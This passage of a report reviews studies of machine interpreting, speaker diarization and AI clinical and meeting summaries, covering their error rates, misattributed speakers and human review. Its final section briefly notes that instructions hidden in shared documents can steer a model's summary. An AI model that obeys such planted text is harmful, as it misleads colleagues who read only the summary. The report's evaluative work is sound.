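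Koshkin and colleagues tested translation from English into Japanese, where word order differs more. OpenAI's service had a higher COMET score than Google's on all five test sets but was slower on every one. On one set, OpenAI's service scored 0.76 with a delay of 4.5 seconds, and Google's scored 0.70 with a delay of 2.0 seconds. Google's service scored higher on BLEU, an older measure that counts how many words match a reference translation. A longer delay may also improve quality very little. In *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation* (2026), ByteDance's system had a delay of 9.4 seconds from English into Japanese and scored 45.5 for quality, while a system from Meta had a delay of 2.4 seconds and scored 42.9.

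Developers are under pressure to make machine interpreting fast. According to *A Pocket Offline Model for Simultaneous Speech Translation* (2026), the 2026 competition at the IWSLT speech translation conference had one category for delays under two seconds and another for delays under four, not counting computing time.

### Machines against human interpreters

In June 2025, researchers at the University of Warsaw held a live event to compare machine and human interpreters. It consisted of a short introduction in Polish, a 40-minute lecture in English by an expert on Japan, and a discussion with questions in Polish (Korybski, Figiel and colleagues, 2026, *Experimenting with Machine Interpreting in the PL-EN Language Pair*). Two EU-accredited interpreters, two students near the end of a master's degree and two commercial AI services all interpreted it at the same time.

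The researchers counted errors in three samples totalling 2,073 words. The accredited interpreters made 11 errors, the students 27, and the two AI services 53 and 51. That is about one error in every 190 words for the accredited interpreters and one in every 40 for the AI services.

These counts give every error equal weight, but a higher proportion of the machines' errors were also serious. At one point the lecturer, quoting a claim by the United States, began "America is...", said "sorry" and corrected the quotation to "The Pacific is our ocean." The accredited interpreters translated only the corrected sentence. One machine produced only the Polish word for "one". The other produced the Polish for "America is sorry. Please circumnavigate the Pacific, it is our ocean."

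A listener would surely notice that something had gone wrong there, but wouldn't know what the lecturer had really said. Other errors were less obvious. In a story about a Japanese woman whose child is taken from her, one service produced "They receive the Japanese, the kids are coming back to America", and then called the woman "he". A listener who didn't know the story might have thought it was just badly told.

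The Warsaw test was small, with one main speaker and services from mid-2025. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) reports a larger test, which compared the February 2026 versions of five commercial systems with 14 professional interpreters and 12 advanced students, working from English into Chinese. The systems were those of Tencent, Microsoft Teams, Youdao, iFlyrec and Doubao. All of them interpreted two halves of a prepared speech about AI by Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, and two halves of an unscripted interview with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

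Two experienced interpreters, one of whom was Ding, marked the results without being told which outputs came from machines. A major error distorted, contradicted or left out a key message. A minor error affected only the precision. The final score was:

score = major errors + (minor errors ÷ 5)

Lower scores are better. On the prepared speech, the best system scored 7.0 on both halves, better than 22 of the 26 human interpreters on one half and 21 on the other. On the interview, the best machine score was 14.4 on both halves, better than only 3 of the 26 humans on one half and 10 on the other. The professionals averaged 7.9 and 9.1. Two of the five systems did worse than every human on all four texts. Ding doesn't reveal which product got which score, so the results can't help anyone choose between them.

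Even when a machine and a human had similar scores, they had usually made different mistakes. On the second half of the speech, the best system scored 7.0 and one of the interpreters scored 7.6:

| | Best system | Interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Key messages distorted | 4 | 0 |
| Key messages left out | 1 | 3 |
| Small changes of meaning | 9 | 4 |
| Small details and list items left out | 0 | 13 |

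The interpreter's errors were omissions, while the machine's were distortions. Listeners probably wouldn't notice either, but a distortion may leave them believing something false, whereas an omission only leaves them with less information. Ding makes the same point, and notes that it is inferred from the types of error because the study didn't test what listeners understood.

A similar difference appears in speeches at the European Parliament. Ioannidis (2026), in *Simultaneous Interpreting and AI Text-Mediated Output*, compared the official Greek interpretation of three English speeches with an AI translation of the text. According to Ding, the interpreter made 49 errors, mostly omissions, and the AI made 28, but their rates of major errors were similar. The AI had a much easier task because it worked from a written text.

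Ding's interview shows why spontaneous speech is hard to interpret. Amodei said "and thank you for having me", and the interviewer replied "Not at all." The best system merged the two remarks, so its Chinese version had Amodei giving thanks for not having to attend in person. When he said "that march has just been constant", meaning steady progress, four of the five systems translated "march" as the month. One system misheard "engineering leads", the people in charge of engineers, as "engineering leaks", and reported a leak of engineering information at Anthropic. None of the human interpreters mistook "march" for the month or reversed the meaning of Amodei's thanks.

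In one half of the prepared speech, speech recognition mistakes, such as "real computing power" for "raw computing power", caused most of each system's major errors, including 4 of the best system's 5. In one half of the interview, they still caused 94% and 83% of the two weakest systems' major errors, but only 2 of the best system's 11. The other nine arose after the recognition step, often because the system had lost the context.

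Ding used only one speech and one interview, so some of the difference may come from the speakers. Amodei also spoke faster, at about 170 words a minute compared with Sunak's 140. Both are native speakers with standard accents, and the sound went directly into the software, so most real meetings would be harder for a machine than either recording.

### In clinics and courtrooms

Results in medicine vary greatly between languages. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) used 14 passages, averaging 79 words, from recordings of doctors talking to patients, including the "ums" and unfinished sentences. In early 2026, a researcher read the passages aloud to Google Translate's voice mode, which translated them into six languages. Trained medical interpreters translated the same passages from the original recordings. Other translators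 then translated both versions back into English, and a clinician who didn't know which version was which judged whether the errors mattered medically.

The app made a medically important error in 28 of its 84 translations, or 33%. The human interpreters made one in 4 of theirs, or 5%, and 3 of those 4 were by the Amharic interpreter. The app made such errors in 2 of 14 passages in Spanish, 2 in Vietnamese, 4 in Amharic, 5 in Arabic, 7 in Swahili and 8 in Burmese.

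One doctor's instruction was "Every morning even if you don't have a headache." After translation it became "If you don't have a headache every morning." A patient could easily think they should take the medicine only when they feel well.

These figures are for whole passages, so the error rate per sentence would be lower. Reading the passages aloud may have made them easier to recognise than the original speech. But some errors may have come from the translation back into English, although that would affect the interpreters' results too.

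The most encouraging medical results are for Spanish. In *Evaluating LingualAI*, Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested an app their own university had developed, using scripted conversations in an ear, nose and throat clinic. Nine bilingual clinicians rated recordings of the app and of certified interpreters on a scale from 1 to 5. The app scored 4.70 for conveying the meaning and 4.75 for terminology, and the interpreters scored 4.82 and 4.81. By the standard the researchers had set in advance, the app was no worse on either measure. It was clearly worse on fluency, at 3.72 compared with 4.86, and the clinicians were less confident about using it with patients.

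That is almost the opposite of the worrying case, in which a translation sounds smooth but is wrong. But the finding comes from scripts in one specialty, and the clinicians often disagreed in their ratings. A good result in one language also may not hold in another. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* describes promising results in heart and lung clinics, but cites earlier work in which ChatGPT did better than Google Translate in Spanish and worse in Vietnamese.

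In *AI, technology and the spoken word*, Braun and Singureanu (2026) presented a test of machine interpreting that used mock trials in English and Romanian. They calculated scores by subtracting the penalty points per 100 words from 100, with more points for more serious errors. The machine scored 93.6% when it interpreted simultaneously into Romanian. When speakers paused for the interpretation, it scored 91.1% into Romanian and 87.6% into English. Professional conference interpreters had scored about 98% in an earlier study, but with different speeches.

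Surprisingly, the machine did worse when it had time to wait, mainly because it left more out. For the question "Where had you been earlier that day?" it produced nothing, which is at least easy to notice. But it turned "What did the officer say or do when you woke up?" into "When did you wake up?", which is a normal question. If the witness answered "At seven", the lawyer might realise that the answer didn't fit. If the witness said "I don't remember", the answer would fit both questions, and the court would have evidence about something nobody had asked.

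Automatic scores may miss this kind of error. The translation of the question about the officer left out the officer but still had a COMET score of 76 out of 100. Another translation scored 92 despite changing "You may read it" to "Maybe you read it", which turns permission into a guess. The comparisons of speed and accuracy mostly rely on COMET and similar measures, so a difference of two or three points between services is weak evidence of which one makes fewer dangerous mistakes.

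### When it happens for real

Some errors have had serious consequences outside tests. An interpreter's blog post, *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026), recounts several cases, two of which ended up in American courts.

In September 2017, a highway patrol officer in Kansas stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora, who spoke very little English, and used Google Translate on a laptop to talk to him. The officer wanted to ask "Can I search the car?", but the Spanish translation was "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which is closer to "Can I look for the car?" Cruz-Zamora said yes, so the officer had no reason to suspect a problem. He found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. In June 2018, a federal court ruled that Cruz-Zamora hadn't clearly consented to the search, and excluded the evidence.

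A Pennsylvania state trooper relied on machine translation even though he could see that it was failing. He stopped Vismani Canales Carmenates in December 2018, and the two passed a phone with Google Translate back and forth. The app left some of the driver's long answers untranslated and turned another into "a bear for the girl the suitcase with the coat over coat". The trooper still went on to search the luggage and the car, although he had professionally translated consent forms in his vehicle. The state's Superior Court upheld the exclusion of the evidence in December 2021.

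Text translation has caused similar harm. In October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photo on Facebook of himself beside a bulldozer, with an Arabic caption that meant "good morning". Facebook automatically translated the caption into Hebrew as "attack them". Israeli police arrested him and questioned him for several hours, reportedly before any Arabic-speaking officer had read the caption.

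All three cases involve systems from 2017 and 2018, which were much weaker than those of 2026. The errors came to light because the original words had survived in some form. The Arabic caption was still there to read, and the courts could examine what the drivers and the officers had said. Most spoken conversations leave no such record, so known incidents are a poor guide to how often such errors do harm.

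## How often are words credited to the wrong person?

A transcript leaves a record that somebody can check, but it can get every word right and still mislead by crediting some of them to the wrong person. One of the interpreting systems in Ding's test made this kind of error in live speech when it merged the interviewer's "Not at all" into Dario Amodei's thanks.

The rate depends heavily on the recording. For office meetings recorded with a single microphone, commercial services appear to credit roughly 2 to 10 words in every 100 to the wrong speaker, based on figures from 2026.

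### How software works out who is speaking

Diarization means splitting a recording into stretches of speech and labelling each with its speaker. A typical system first detects speech and cuts it into short segments. For each segment, a neural network computes an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice. The software groups segments with similar embeddings and gives each group a label, such as "speaker 1". A speech recogniser transcribes the words and records when each one starts, and the software assigns each word to the speaker label for that moment.

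Overlapping talk is hard to attribute because the segment contains two voices, and its embedding may not match either of them. If everyone wears a microphone, each channel carries mostly one voice. A single microphone on the table picks up everyone, so the software has to tell people apart by their voices alone.

Short replies are hard to attribute too. He, Guan and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback*, note that embeddings from very short clips, such as a single word, can be unreliable. In their example from a real research meeting, one person offered to explain something, a second said "Yeah", a third asked whether the code had good annotations, and the first answered at some length. Google's recogniser returned all of this as one block, and the system credited it to the person who had only said "Yeah".

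The software usually has to estimate how many people are present. It may merge two similar voices into one speaker, or split one person into two if they walk into another room and sound different. A television or a bystander adds a voice from outside the conversation.

Even correct speaker labels can end up on the wrong words, because the recogniser's timings may not match the diarization system's. A small mismatch matters little in the middle of a long speech, but at a change of speaker it can credit a whole "yes" or "no" to the other person.

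### Two ways to count the errors

Diarization error rate (DER) measures time:

DER = (speech missed + non-speech labelled as speech + speech given to the wrong speaker) ÷ total speaking time

The other common measure, cpWER, counts words. The scorer joins up all the words the transcript credits to each speaker label, matches each label to the real speaker it fits best, and calculates word error rate (WER) as usual. A word credited to the wrong person generally counts as two errors, because it is missing from one person's words and added to another's. Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues (2025) explain this for a closely related measure in *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition*.

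Suppose Ana tells Ben, "The consultants say we should close the Leeds office." She pauses, then adds, "Yes, I agree." Ben immediately asks, "But what about the staff?" The software mistakes Ana's pause for the change of speaker, so the transcript has Ben saying, "Yes, I agree. But what about the staff?" Ben now appears to support a closure he had doubts about, and Ana, who supported it, appears only to have reported what the consultants think.

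All 17 words are correct, so the WER is zero. Three words are missing from Ana's part and three are extra in Ben's, so the cpWER is 6 ÷ 17, or 35%. If the exchange contains six seconds of speech and "Yes, I agree" lasts one second, the DER is 17%.

The error shows up in both measures here because the example is so short. In a long meeting, the same mistake would barely change the cpWER. It may change the DER even less, because scorers often ignore a fraction of a second around each change of speaker to allow for human annotators' inexact timings. Much of a brief "yes" can fall within that margin.

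### Six systems and 129 meetings

*Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (Vispute, Mishra and Saxena, September 2026) tested five commercial services on 129 real office meetings with three to seven speakers each. It also tested ThyVoice, which the researchers built at their company, Foyer, so they have an interest in the outcome. Each system received audio from a single device in the room. The researchers then repeated the test with added room noise, background chatter and sounds such as typing.

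| System | WER, original | cpWER, original | WER, noisy | cpWER, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | 30.4% | 33.6% | 35.8% | 43.6% |
| ThyVoice | 33.1% | 35.5% | 43.4% | 51.4% |
| AssemblyAI | 31.9% | 37.2% | 39.7% | 51.4% |
| PyannoteAI | 32.7% | 39.5% | 42.3% | 52.7% |
| OpenAI | 39.3% | 47.2% | 47.0% | 63.9% |
| Deepgram | 31.7% | 55.1% | 50.3% | 74.1% |

Even the word error rates are far above the 4.4% that leading speech recognisers score on a standard ranking. People talked over each other for about 30% of the speech in these meetings, and every system's most common error was leaving words out.

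AssemblyAI and Deepgram had almost the same WER on the original recordings, but their cpWERs differed by 18 points. Someone choosing between them on WER alone would not have seen this difference.

For ElevenLabs, AssemblyAI and Deepgram, both scores come from the speaker-labelled transcript, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how many words were credited to the wrong person. On the original recordings, Deepgram's transcripts have 9.6 more missing words and 9.6 more added words per 100 spoken when the scoring takes speakers into account than when it ignores them. We would expect this if about 10 words in every 100 were credited to the wrong person. The same calculation gives about 3 for ElevenLabs and 2 for AssemblyAI. With noise, it gives about 10 for Deepgram, 4 for ElevenLabs and 5 for AssemblyAI.

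These estimates may be too low, because ordinary WER already penalises a transcript that puts overlapping remarks in a different order from the reference. The calculation doesn't work for the other three systems, because their WERs come from a separate transcription service or from the recogniser alone.

The DER results suggest a similar range. The five commercial services credited 4% to 12% of speaking time to the wrong speaker on the original recordings, and 7% to 15% on the noisy ones.

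Most of the services can't show two people speaking at once. ElevenLabs, AssemblyAI and Deepgram return one speaker for each word, with no separate timeline of who was talking. OpenAI's service returns timed segments, but they showed only 0.1% of the overlapping speech as overlapping. PyannoteAI's segments showed 68%, or 54% with noise. If Ben says "no" while Ana is still talking, a reader can't tell from a one-speaker-at-a-time transcript that he interrupted her, even if the transcript includes the "no" and credits it to him.

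### Keeping track of people between meetings

The standard cpWER matches labels to people afresh for each recording, so it doesn't matter if "speaker 2" is Ana on Monday and Ben on Tuesday. It matters a great deal to somebody who asks an AI assistant what Ana has promised this month. Vispute and colleagues therefore also calculated cpWER with a single set of identities for all 129 meetings, which had only 12 participants between them. These are the results for the original recordings:

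| System | cpWER, each meeting separately | cpWER, one set of identities | People identified (really 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThyVoice | 35.5% | 34.9% | 14 |
| ElevenLabs | 33.6% | 36.1% | 14–16 |
| PyannoteAI | 39.5% | 44.8% | 75 |
| AssemblyAI | 37.2% | 48.3% | 14 |
| Deepgram | 55.1% | 58.7% | 26 |
| OpenAI | 47.2% | 61.1% | 71 |

Noise made this much worse. With OpenAI's transcripts, the 12 people appeared as 124 different speakers. The cpWER rose most for ElevenLabs on recordings of two dinner parties, which the researchers cut into five-minute pieces. It went from 44.3% to 74.2% when speaker identities had to stay consistent across the pieces.

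ThyVoice beat every commercial service on this measure, which the researchers consider the most important, but ElevenLabs beat ThyVoice on standard cpWER. The researchers ran ElevenLabs three times on each version of the office meetings, and its best run beat ThyVoice's single run both with and without noise, so the two services were closer than the averages suggest. Because the researchers connected all five commercial services to the same PyannoteAI tool for matching voices, the comparison does not directly test the vendors' own products for recognising people.

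ThyVoice stores a sample of each person's voice, and overlapping speech can contaminate that sample. On 20 of the meetings, the researchers compared two versions that transcribed overlapping speech in the same way. With persistent identities, cpWER was 41.4% for the version that used only clean speech to identify people and 67.8% for the version that also used overlapping speech.

### Clinicians and patients

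Diarization ought to be easier in a consultation, where there are often only two speakers and one of them asks most of the questions. In *From Who Said What to Who They Are*, Chen, Ho and colleagues (2025) tested it on ten recordings of real home-care visits, averaging 25 minutes. They chose recordings with a range of difficulties, including a television in the background, family members joining in, and clinicians and patients with similar voices.

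Amazon's commercial transcription service credited 11.3% of the speech to the wrong person, and a combination of free tools credited 9.6% to the wrong person. Amazon's overall diarization error rate, which also counts missed speech and non-speech labelled as speech, was 29.3%.

The researchers then used GPT-4.1 to identify each speaker from the transcript and merge labels that belonged to the same person. In one visit, the software had split one speaker into two after a change in the sound, and GPT-4.1 identified them as the same person from the conversation. The full method cut the share of speech credited to the wrong person to 2.8%.

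GPT-4.1 was much less useful for attributing individual remarks. When it decided who was speaking in segments where the voice evidence conflicted, slightly more speech was credited to the wrong person than before. A likely reason is that either person in a conversation could make a remark like "yes, I agree".

Naming speakers can also introduce errors. In another recording, GPT-4.1 described one voice as an unidentified helper or family member, while Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, labelled it "Pharmacist". A later reader would probably trust a remark about doses more if it seemed to come from a pharmacist.

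Ten deliberately difficult recordings can't give a typical error rate for clinics, and the test didn't include any of the AI scribes now on sale.

### Do the errors reach the summary?

Many people read only the summary of a meeting, so it matters whether wrong speaker labels carry over into it. Cornell and colleagues reviewed two rounds of the CHiME competition for transcribing distant speech. They think language models are remarkably good at compensating for faulty transcripts, including some wrong speaker labels.

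Researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash summarise competing systems' transcripts of office meetings in about 200 words each, and told it to say who said what. The transcripts' error rates ranged from about 11% to about 70%, measured with a version of cpWER that also accounts for timing. But when GPT-4o and other automatic measures were used to score the summaries, most differences between systems were too small to be meaningful.

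Those scores may be a poor measure of attribution, though. For comparison, the researchers deliberately damaged some transcripts, including one version that kept every word but assigned each utterance to a random speaker. A summary of that version could hardly have been reliable about who said what, yet they report a clear drop in scores only for the two versions in which they had deleted half the words. If random labels barely affect the scores, good scores aren't evidence that the model has repaired the labels. One measure, GPT-4o's rating of factual consistency, did tend to fall as transcripts got worse.

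Other researchers warn that a wrong speaker label can do more damage than a missing word. Vispute and colleagues argue that it can credit a commitment to someone who didn't make it, but they leave measuring how often this happens to future work. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a scheme for classifying errors in conversation summaries, treats speaker misattribution as a form of hallucination.

Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *OSynth*, come closer to measuring how often commitments are credited to the wrong person. The researchers, who work at Otter.ai, the maker of a meeting note-taker, tested whether AI systems listed each action item under the right person's name. They used 238 synthetic meetings, for which Claude wrote the scripts and a computer generated the voices, so they knew exactly who had agreed to do what.

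Given only the audio, a set of OpenAI models that included GPT-5.5 got 48.5% of the names right, and a set of Gemini models got 6.9%. These figures are partly unfair, because the systems had to guess names that might never have been clearly audible. In one case, Devon Ashby became "Bevan". The two scores also aren't comparable, because the researchers gave the OpenAI models credit for partly correct names but required exact matches from Gemini.

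The systems did much better when they also had samples of each person's voice, lists of the possible people, and related emails and slides. The OpenAI models then named the right person for 69% of tasks and the Gemini models for 63%. The scores don't separate tasks given to the wrong colleague from those with a garbled name or none at all. A missing name prompts somebody to ask whose job it is, but a wrong one may not.

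An action item can describe the task well even when it names the wrong person. Given only audio, the Gemini models got few of the names right, but their task descriptions scored 3.55 out of 5, slightly higher than those of the OpenAI models.

The two sides are therefore mostly addressing different questions. A language model can recover the gist of a meeting from a poor transcript, and it can sometimes recognise that two labels belong to one person. There is much less evidence that it can work out who made a particular promise once the label is wrong. Neither test measured how many commitments in real meetings are credited to the wrong person.

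### Correcting labels during the meeting

The people in a meeting usually know who said what, so they could correct wrong speaker labels as it goes on. One system lets them do this by speaking. Everyone records a few seconds of speech at the start. During the meeting, GPT-4o keeps producing short summaries of who has just said what, because a running transcript is too much to read while talking. A participant who sees a mistake can say something like, "Hey Cobi, it wasn't Sara who mentioned overfitting; it was Rosa." GPT-4o then finds the passage and changes the label. If the passage is between 5 and 20 seconds long, the system also stores it as a new sample of Rosa's voice.

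In 16 recorded meetings, the share of speech credited to the wrong person fell from 22.1% to 10.4%, excluding overlapping speech. An automatic step that splits up blocks containing several speakers accounted for the drop to 17.3%. Correcting labels without storing new voice samples brought no further improvement, so the benefit of a correction seems to come almost entirely from helping the system recognise that person later.

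However, GPT-4o simulated the participants, and it could compare each summary with the correct transcript. Real people have to be looking at the summary to catch an error, and they have to rely on memory. The simulated participants corrected the system about once every 105 seconds, which most people in meetings probably wouldn't tolerate.

The researchers also tried a simpler version in three discussions totalling 51 minutes. The three participants, all co-authors, made 13 corrections, and the system detected 9 of them. A correction typically took 18.5 seconds, and corrections took up nearly 8% of the discussion time. That could be worthwhile for a decision about money or treatment, but few people would take that long to correct who made a passing remark.

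### The officer and the frog

In December 2025, the police department in Heber City, Utah, was testing software that drafts reports from body-camera recordings. In one draft, the software wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. It had picked up dialogue from *The Princess and the Frog*, a Disney film playing in the background, a sergeant told FOX 13 News for *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*. "That's when we learned the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports," he said.

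The story spread in January 2026 through articles such as Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026). The department was testing two products, Code Four and Axon's Draft One, and FOX 13 News doesn't specify which wrote the draft. Techdirt's *Report Says AI That Hallucinated A Cop Into A Frog Is Making* (2026) attributes it to Draft One.

Nobody seems to have been harmed, because no officer could have missed the mistake. If the television had been showing a crime drama, the draft might have contained a threat or a confession, and an officer writing it up hours later might have believed that someone in the room had said it. Draft One has an optional feature that inserts silly sentences into drafts to check that officers are reading them. Techdirt reports that, according to Axon's chief executive, most police agencies have chosen not to turn it on.

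## What do AI summaries and notes get wrong, and does later review catch it?

The Heber City software mistook a film for part of the conversation. A summary can also be wrong when the software gets every word and speaker right, because summarising involves choosing what to keep, what to combine and how firmly to state it. The usual safeguard is for a professional to read and sign the result. In the few experiments that have tested this kind of review, people caught between about a quarter and 60% of the errors.

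### How condensing creates errors

All summaries leave things out, and shorter ones leave out more. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, had Meta's Llama 3.3 summarise several kinds of medical text, then had GPT-5 mark every important source sentence that was missing from the summary. Consultation notes had about half as many sentences as the transcripts, and GPT-5 marked 11.4% of the source sentences as missing. Hospital discharge summaries had a tenth as many sentences as the records they summarised, and GPT-5 marked 61.0%. No summary that short could have covered so much, so the 61.0% partly reflects how readily GPT-5 counted sentences as important.

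AI notes sometimes leave out the information that explains the rest of the note. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of three commercial AI scribes, describes a clinician who told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis. The note included the advice that followed from this diagnosis but not the diagnosis itself, so a later doctor would see a plan without the reason for it. All 53 findings of this type came from one product, which suggests that its note format caused these omissions.

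Summaries also join things that were separate in the conversation. One clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics, and a scribe listed both as prescribed. Another suggested a thumb splint, then immediately changed it to an arm brace, but two of the scribes recorded the splint as treatment given. *DIAL-SUMMER*, the scheme for classifying errors in conversation summaries, has a "wrong linking" category for summaries that connect the wrong items from a conversation. Searching the transcript for the words in the summary wouldn't expose such an error, because they are all there.

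Spoken plans are often tentative, and summaries can easily lose that uncertainty. In one consultation, somebody still had to arrange an ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) with reception, but an AI scribe recorded it as done that day. The next doctor might waste time looking for the result or assume it was normal. Human note-takers drop hedges too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinician-written note that turned "i think you've got a little contusion" into a definite diagnosis.

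Clinical notes follow a standard pattern, and AI scribes tend to complete it even when the conversation didn't supply the content. Two of the three scribes wrote up physical examination findings for phone consultations, where no examination was possible. In one of these calls, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, and the note still had an examination section describing the rash. When a patient's name was inaudible, one scribe called the patient "Gemzar", which is a brand of chemotherapy drug. Whisper similarly tends to produce "thank you" when nobody is speaking.

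Telling a model not to add anything doesn't reliably stop it from doing so. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) looked at a simpler task, in which four language models rewrote citizens' contributions to a public consultation more clearly. Of the models' errors, 72% were analysis or conclusions the citizens had not expressed, even when the prompt specifically ruled this out. Only 12% came from misunderstanding the text or leaving out something important.

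Speech recognition mistakes can't explain all the errors in the scribes' notes either. Two of the scribes worked from recordings, and Fox and colleagues found at least one error in 40.4% and 42.3% of their notes. The third was given a written transcript, so it did no speech recognition, but 21.3% of its notes still had at least one error. Speech recognition may account for some of the difference, but the products also differ in other ways.

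### One note in three

The audit dates from August 2026 and covers 142 consultations. Of these, 57 were recordings of British GPs with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American appointments, and the researchers wrote the other 40. One scribe produced notes in two formats, so there were 565 notes in all. The researchers don't name the products.

AI models did most of the checking. Claude Opus 5 went through every note 12 times, looking for a particular kind of error on 11 of the passes and for anything else on the other. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each compared the note with the transcript and tried to refute each of the 5,898, with instructions to reject an error if the note was at all defensible. Another GPT model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings from 177 notes (31.3% of all the notes).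 Many were duplicates from different passes, and the researchers estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors.

About a third of the findings were statements the scribe got wrong, 29% were additions and 23% were omissions. The largest group concerned allergies and medication. One clinician told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave "500mg up to four times daily", which is half the dose. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and a scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin. If that patient were having a heart attack, a doctor who trusted the note might withhold aspirin, a standard treatment.

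The test was unfair to the scribes in that none of them had access to a patient record, which in a real clinic would often supply the patient's name and sex. If invented identities and dates are not counted as errors, the share of notes with an error falls from 31.3% to 24.8%.

Two clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing which ones the AI panel had accepted. One, a physician among the authors, upheld 20 of 21, and the other, who was not involved in the study, upheld 12 of 12. But their samples included 13 findings that the panel had rejected, and they judged all 13 to be real errors. The panel may have been too strict, or clinicians may tend to agree when shown a possible error and asked if it is real.

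The researchers then tested how much their result depended on the standard they had applied. They had Claude review 115 of the notes again, with 1,295 possible errors, under a more lenient instruction. This time Claude was told to keep any possible error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
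|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same notes therefore have an error rate of 28% or 97%, depending on the instruction. Both rates can be right because they measure different things. Nearly every note contained something a careful editor would change, while just over a quarter contained an error that a hostile reviewer couldn't dismiss. The rate also depended on the model, since GPT-5.5 found errors in twice as many notes as Claude under the same strict instruction.

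Fox and colleagues did the work at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI systems. Composo has no scribe of its own in the comparison, but a high error rate is good for its business. To its credit, the team used none of Composo's commercial products, published its prompts and all 618 findings, and reported the experiment that makes its headline figure look fragile. The notes are not public because the scribes' terms of service restrict republication, so outsiders can check the findings only against the transcripts.

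The audit also had no human-written notes for the same consultations, so it can't show whether the scribes did better or worse than the doctors would have. A comparison at the US Veterans Health Administration did include such notes.

### Why other audits give different rates

Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts from their own appointments. They reported omissions in 18% of the drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, and real information that the scribe had wrongly included or attributed in 9.3%. Two-thirds of the drafts had no reported problems.

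The doctors also rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. In 19 drafts, or 5.3%, at least one error scored 4 or 5 out of 5. One draft told a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which wasn't the plan, and another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 would have contained an error this serious before the doctors edited them.

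These results don't show that the Davis scribe was better than the three in the audit, or that scribes got worse between 2024 and 2026. The Davis doctors judged the drafts from memory, while the AI panel had a transcript. At Davis, an omission meant something the doctor would have included in their own note, which varies from doctor to doctor. The doctors were volunteers and early adopters, and most of them rated fewer than the 20 drafts requested. They may also have missed errors, and nobody checked their ratings against a recording.

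Omissions are the only type of error for which both studies report the share of notes affected. The audit found them in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% at Davis. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the studies' methods have almost nothing else in common.

*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites a review of nearly 13,000 sentences that found an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47%. Fox and colleagues point out that hallucinations there are a share of the sentences in the note, while omissions are a share of the sentences in the transcript. If a transcript has 100 sentences and the note has 30, these rates would give about 3.5 omissions and 0.4 hallucinations per consultation. Omissions would then outnumber hallucinations by about eight to one, even though the omission rate is only about twice the hallucination rate.

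Some studies report each type of error as a share of all errors, rather than the share of notes or sentences that contain it. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors in three earlier audits that Fox and colleagues reviewed, but 23% in their own. Their AI panel upheld 6% of the omissions put to it, compared with 25% of the fabrications. An omission is much easier to defend than a fabrication, because one can argue that the note didn't need the missing fact.

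Even for a single product, the measured error rate can depend on who reviews the notes. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a set of AI notes and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. A clinic can learn little from comparing two vendors' published error rates unless it knows who counted the errors and under what instructions.

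### Summaries of meetings

There is much less evidence on meetings. The tests by Cornell, Porada and their colleagues mostly concern who said what, and neither gives a rate of false statements in the summaries people actually receive.

AI summaries could easily contain the same kinds of mistake. In the invented exchange about the Leeds office, Ana reported the consultants' view and agreed with it, and Ben asked about the staff. A summary might read, "The team agreed to close the Leeds office and will review staffing." That turns one person's opinion into a decision and Ben's objection into a task. Both topics did come up, so a colleague who missed the meeting would have no reason to question the summary.

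A summary can also mislead by getting the order of events wrong. If a group agrees on a plan and drops it ten minutes later, a summary that reverses the two events records the opposite of what the group decided. *DIAL-SUMMER* has one category for this error and another for turns that the summary misses. However, the scheme was developed on chats between one person and an AI assistant, which are far tidier than a six-person meeting.

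People can also steer a summary on purpose. A participant who knows that software is taking notes can repeat a point in the words they want in the minutes, or announce a "decision" that nobody has made. Someone can also hide instructions in a shared document or message, and the model may follow them. A colleague who reads only the summary probably can't tell that either has happened.

### Does a professional's signature catch the errors?

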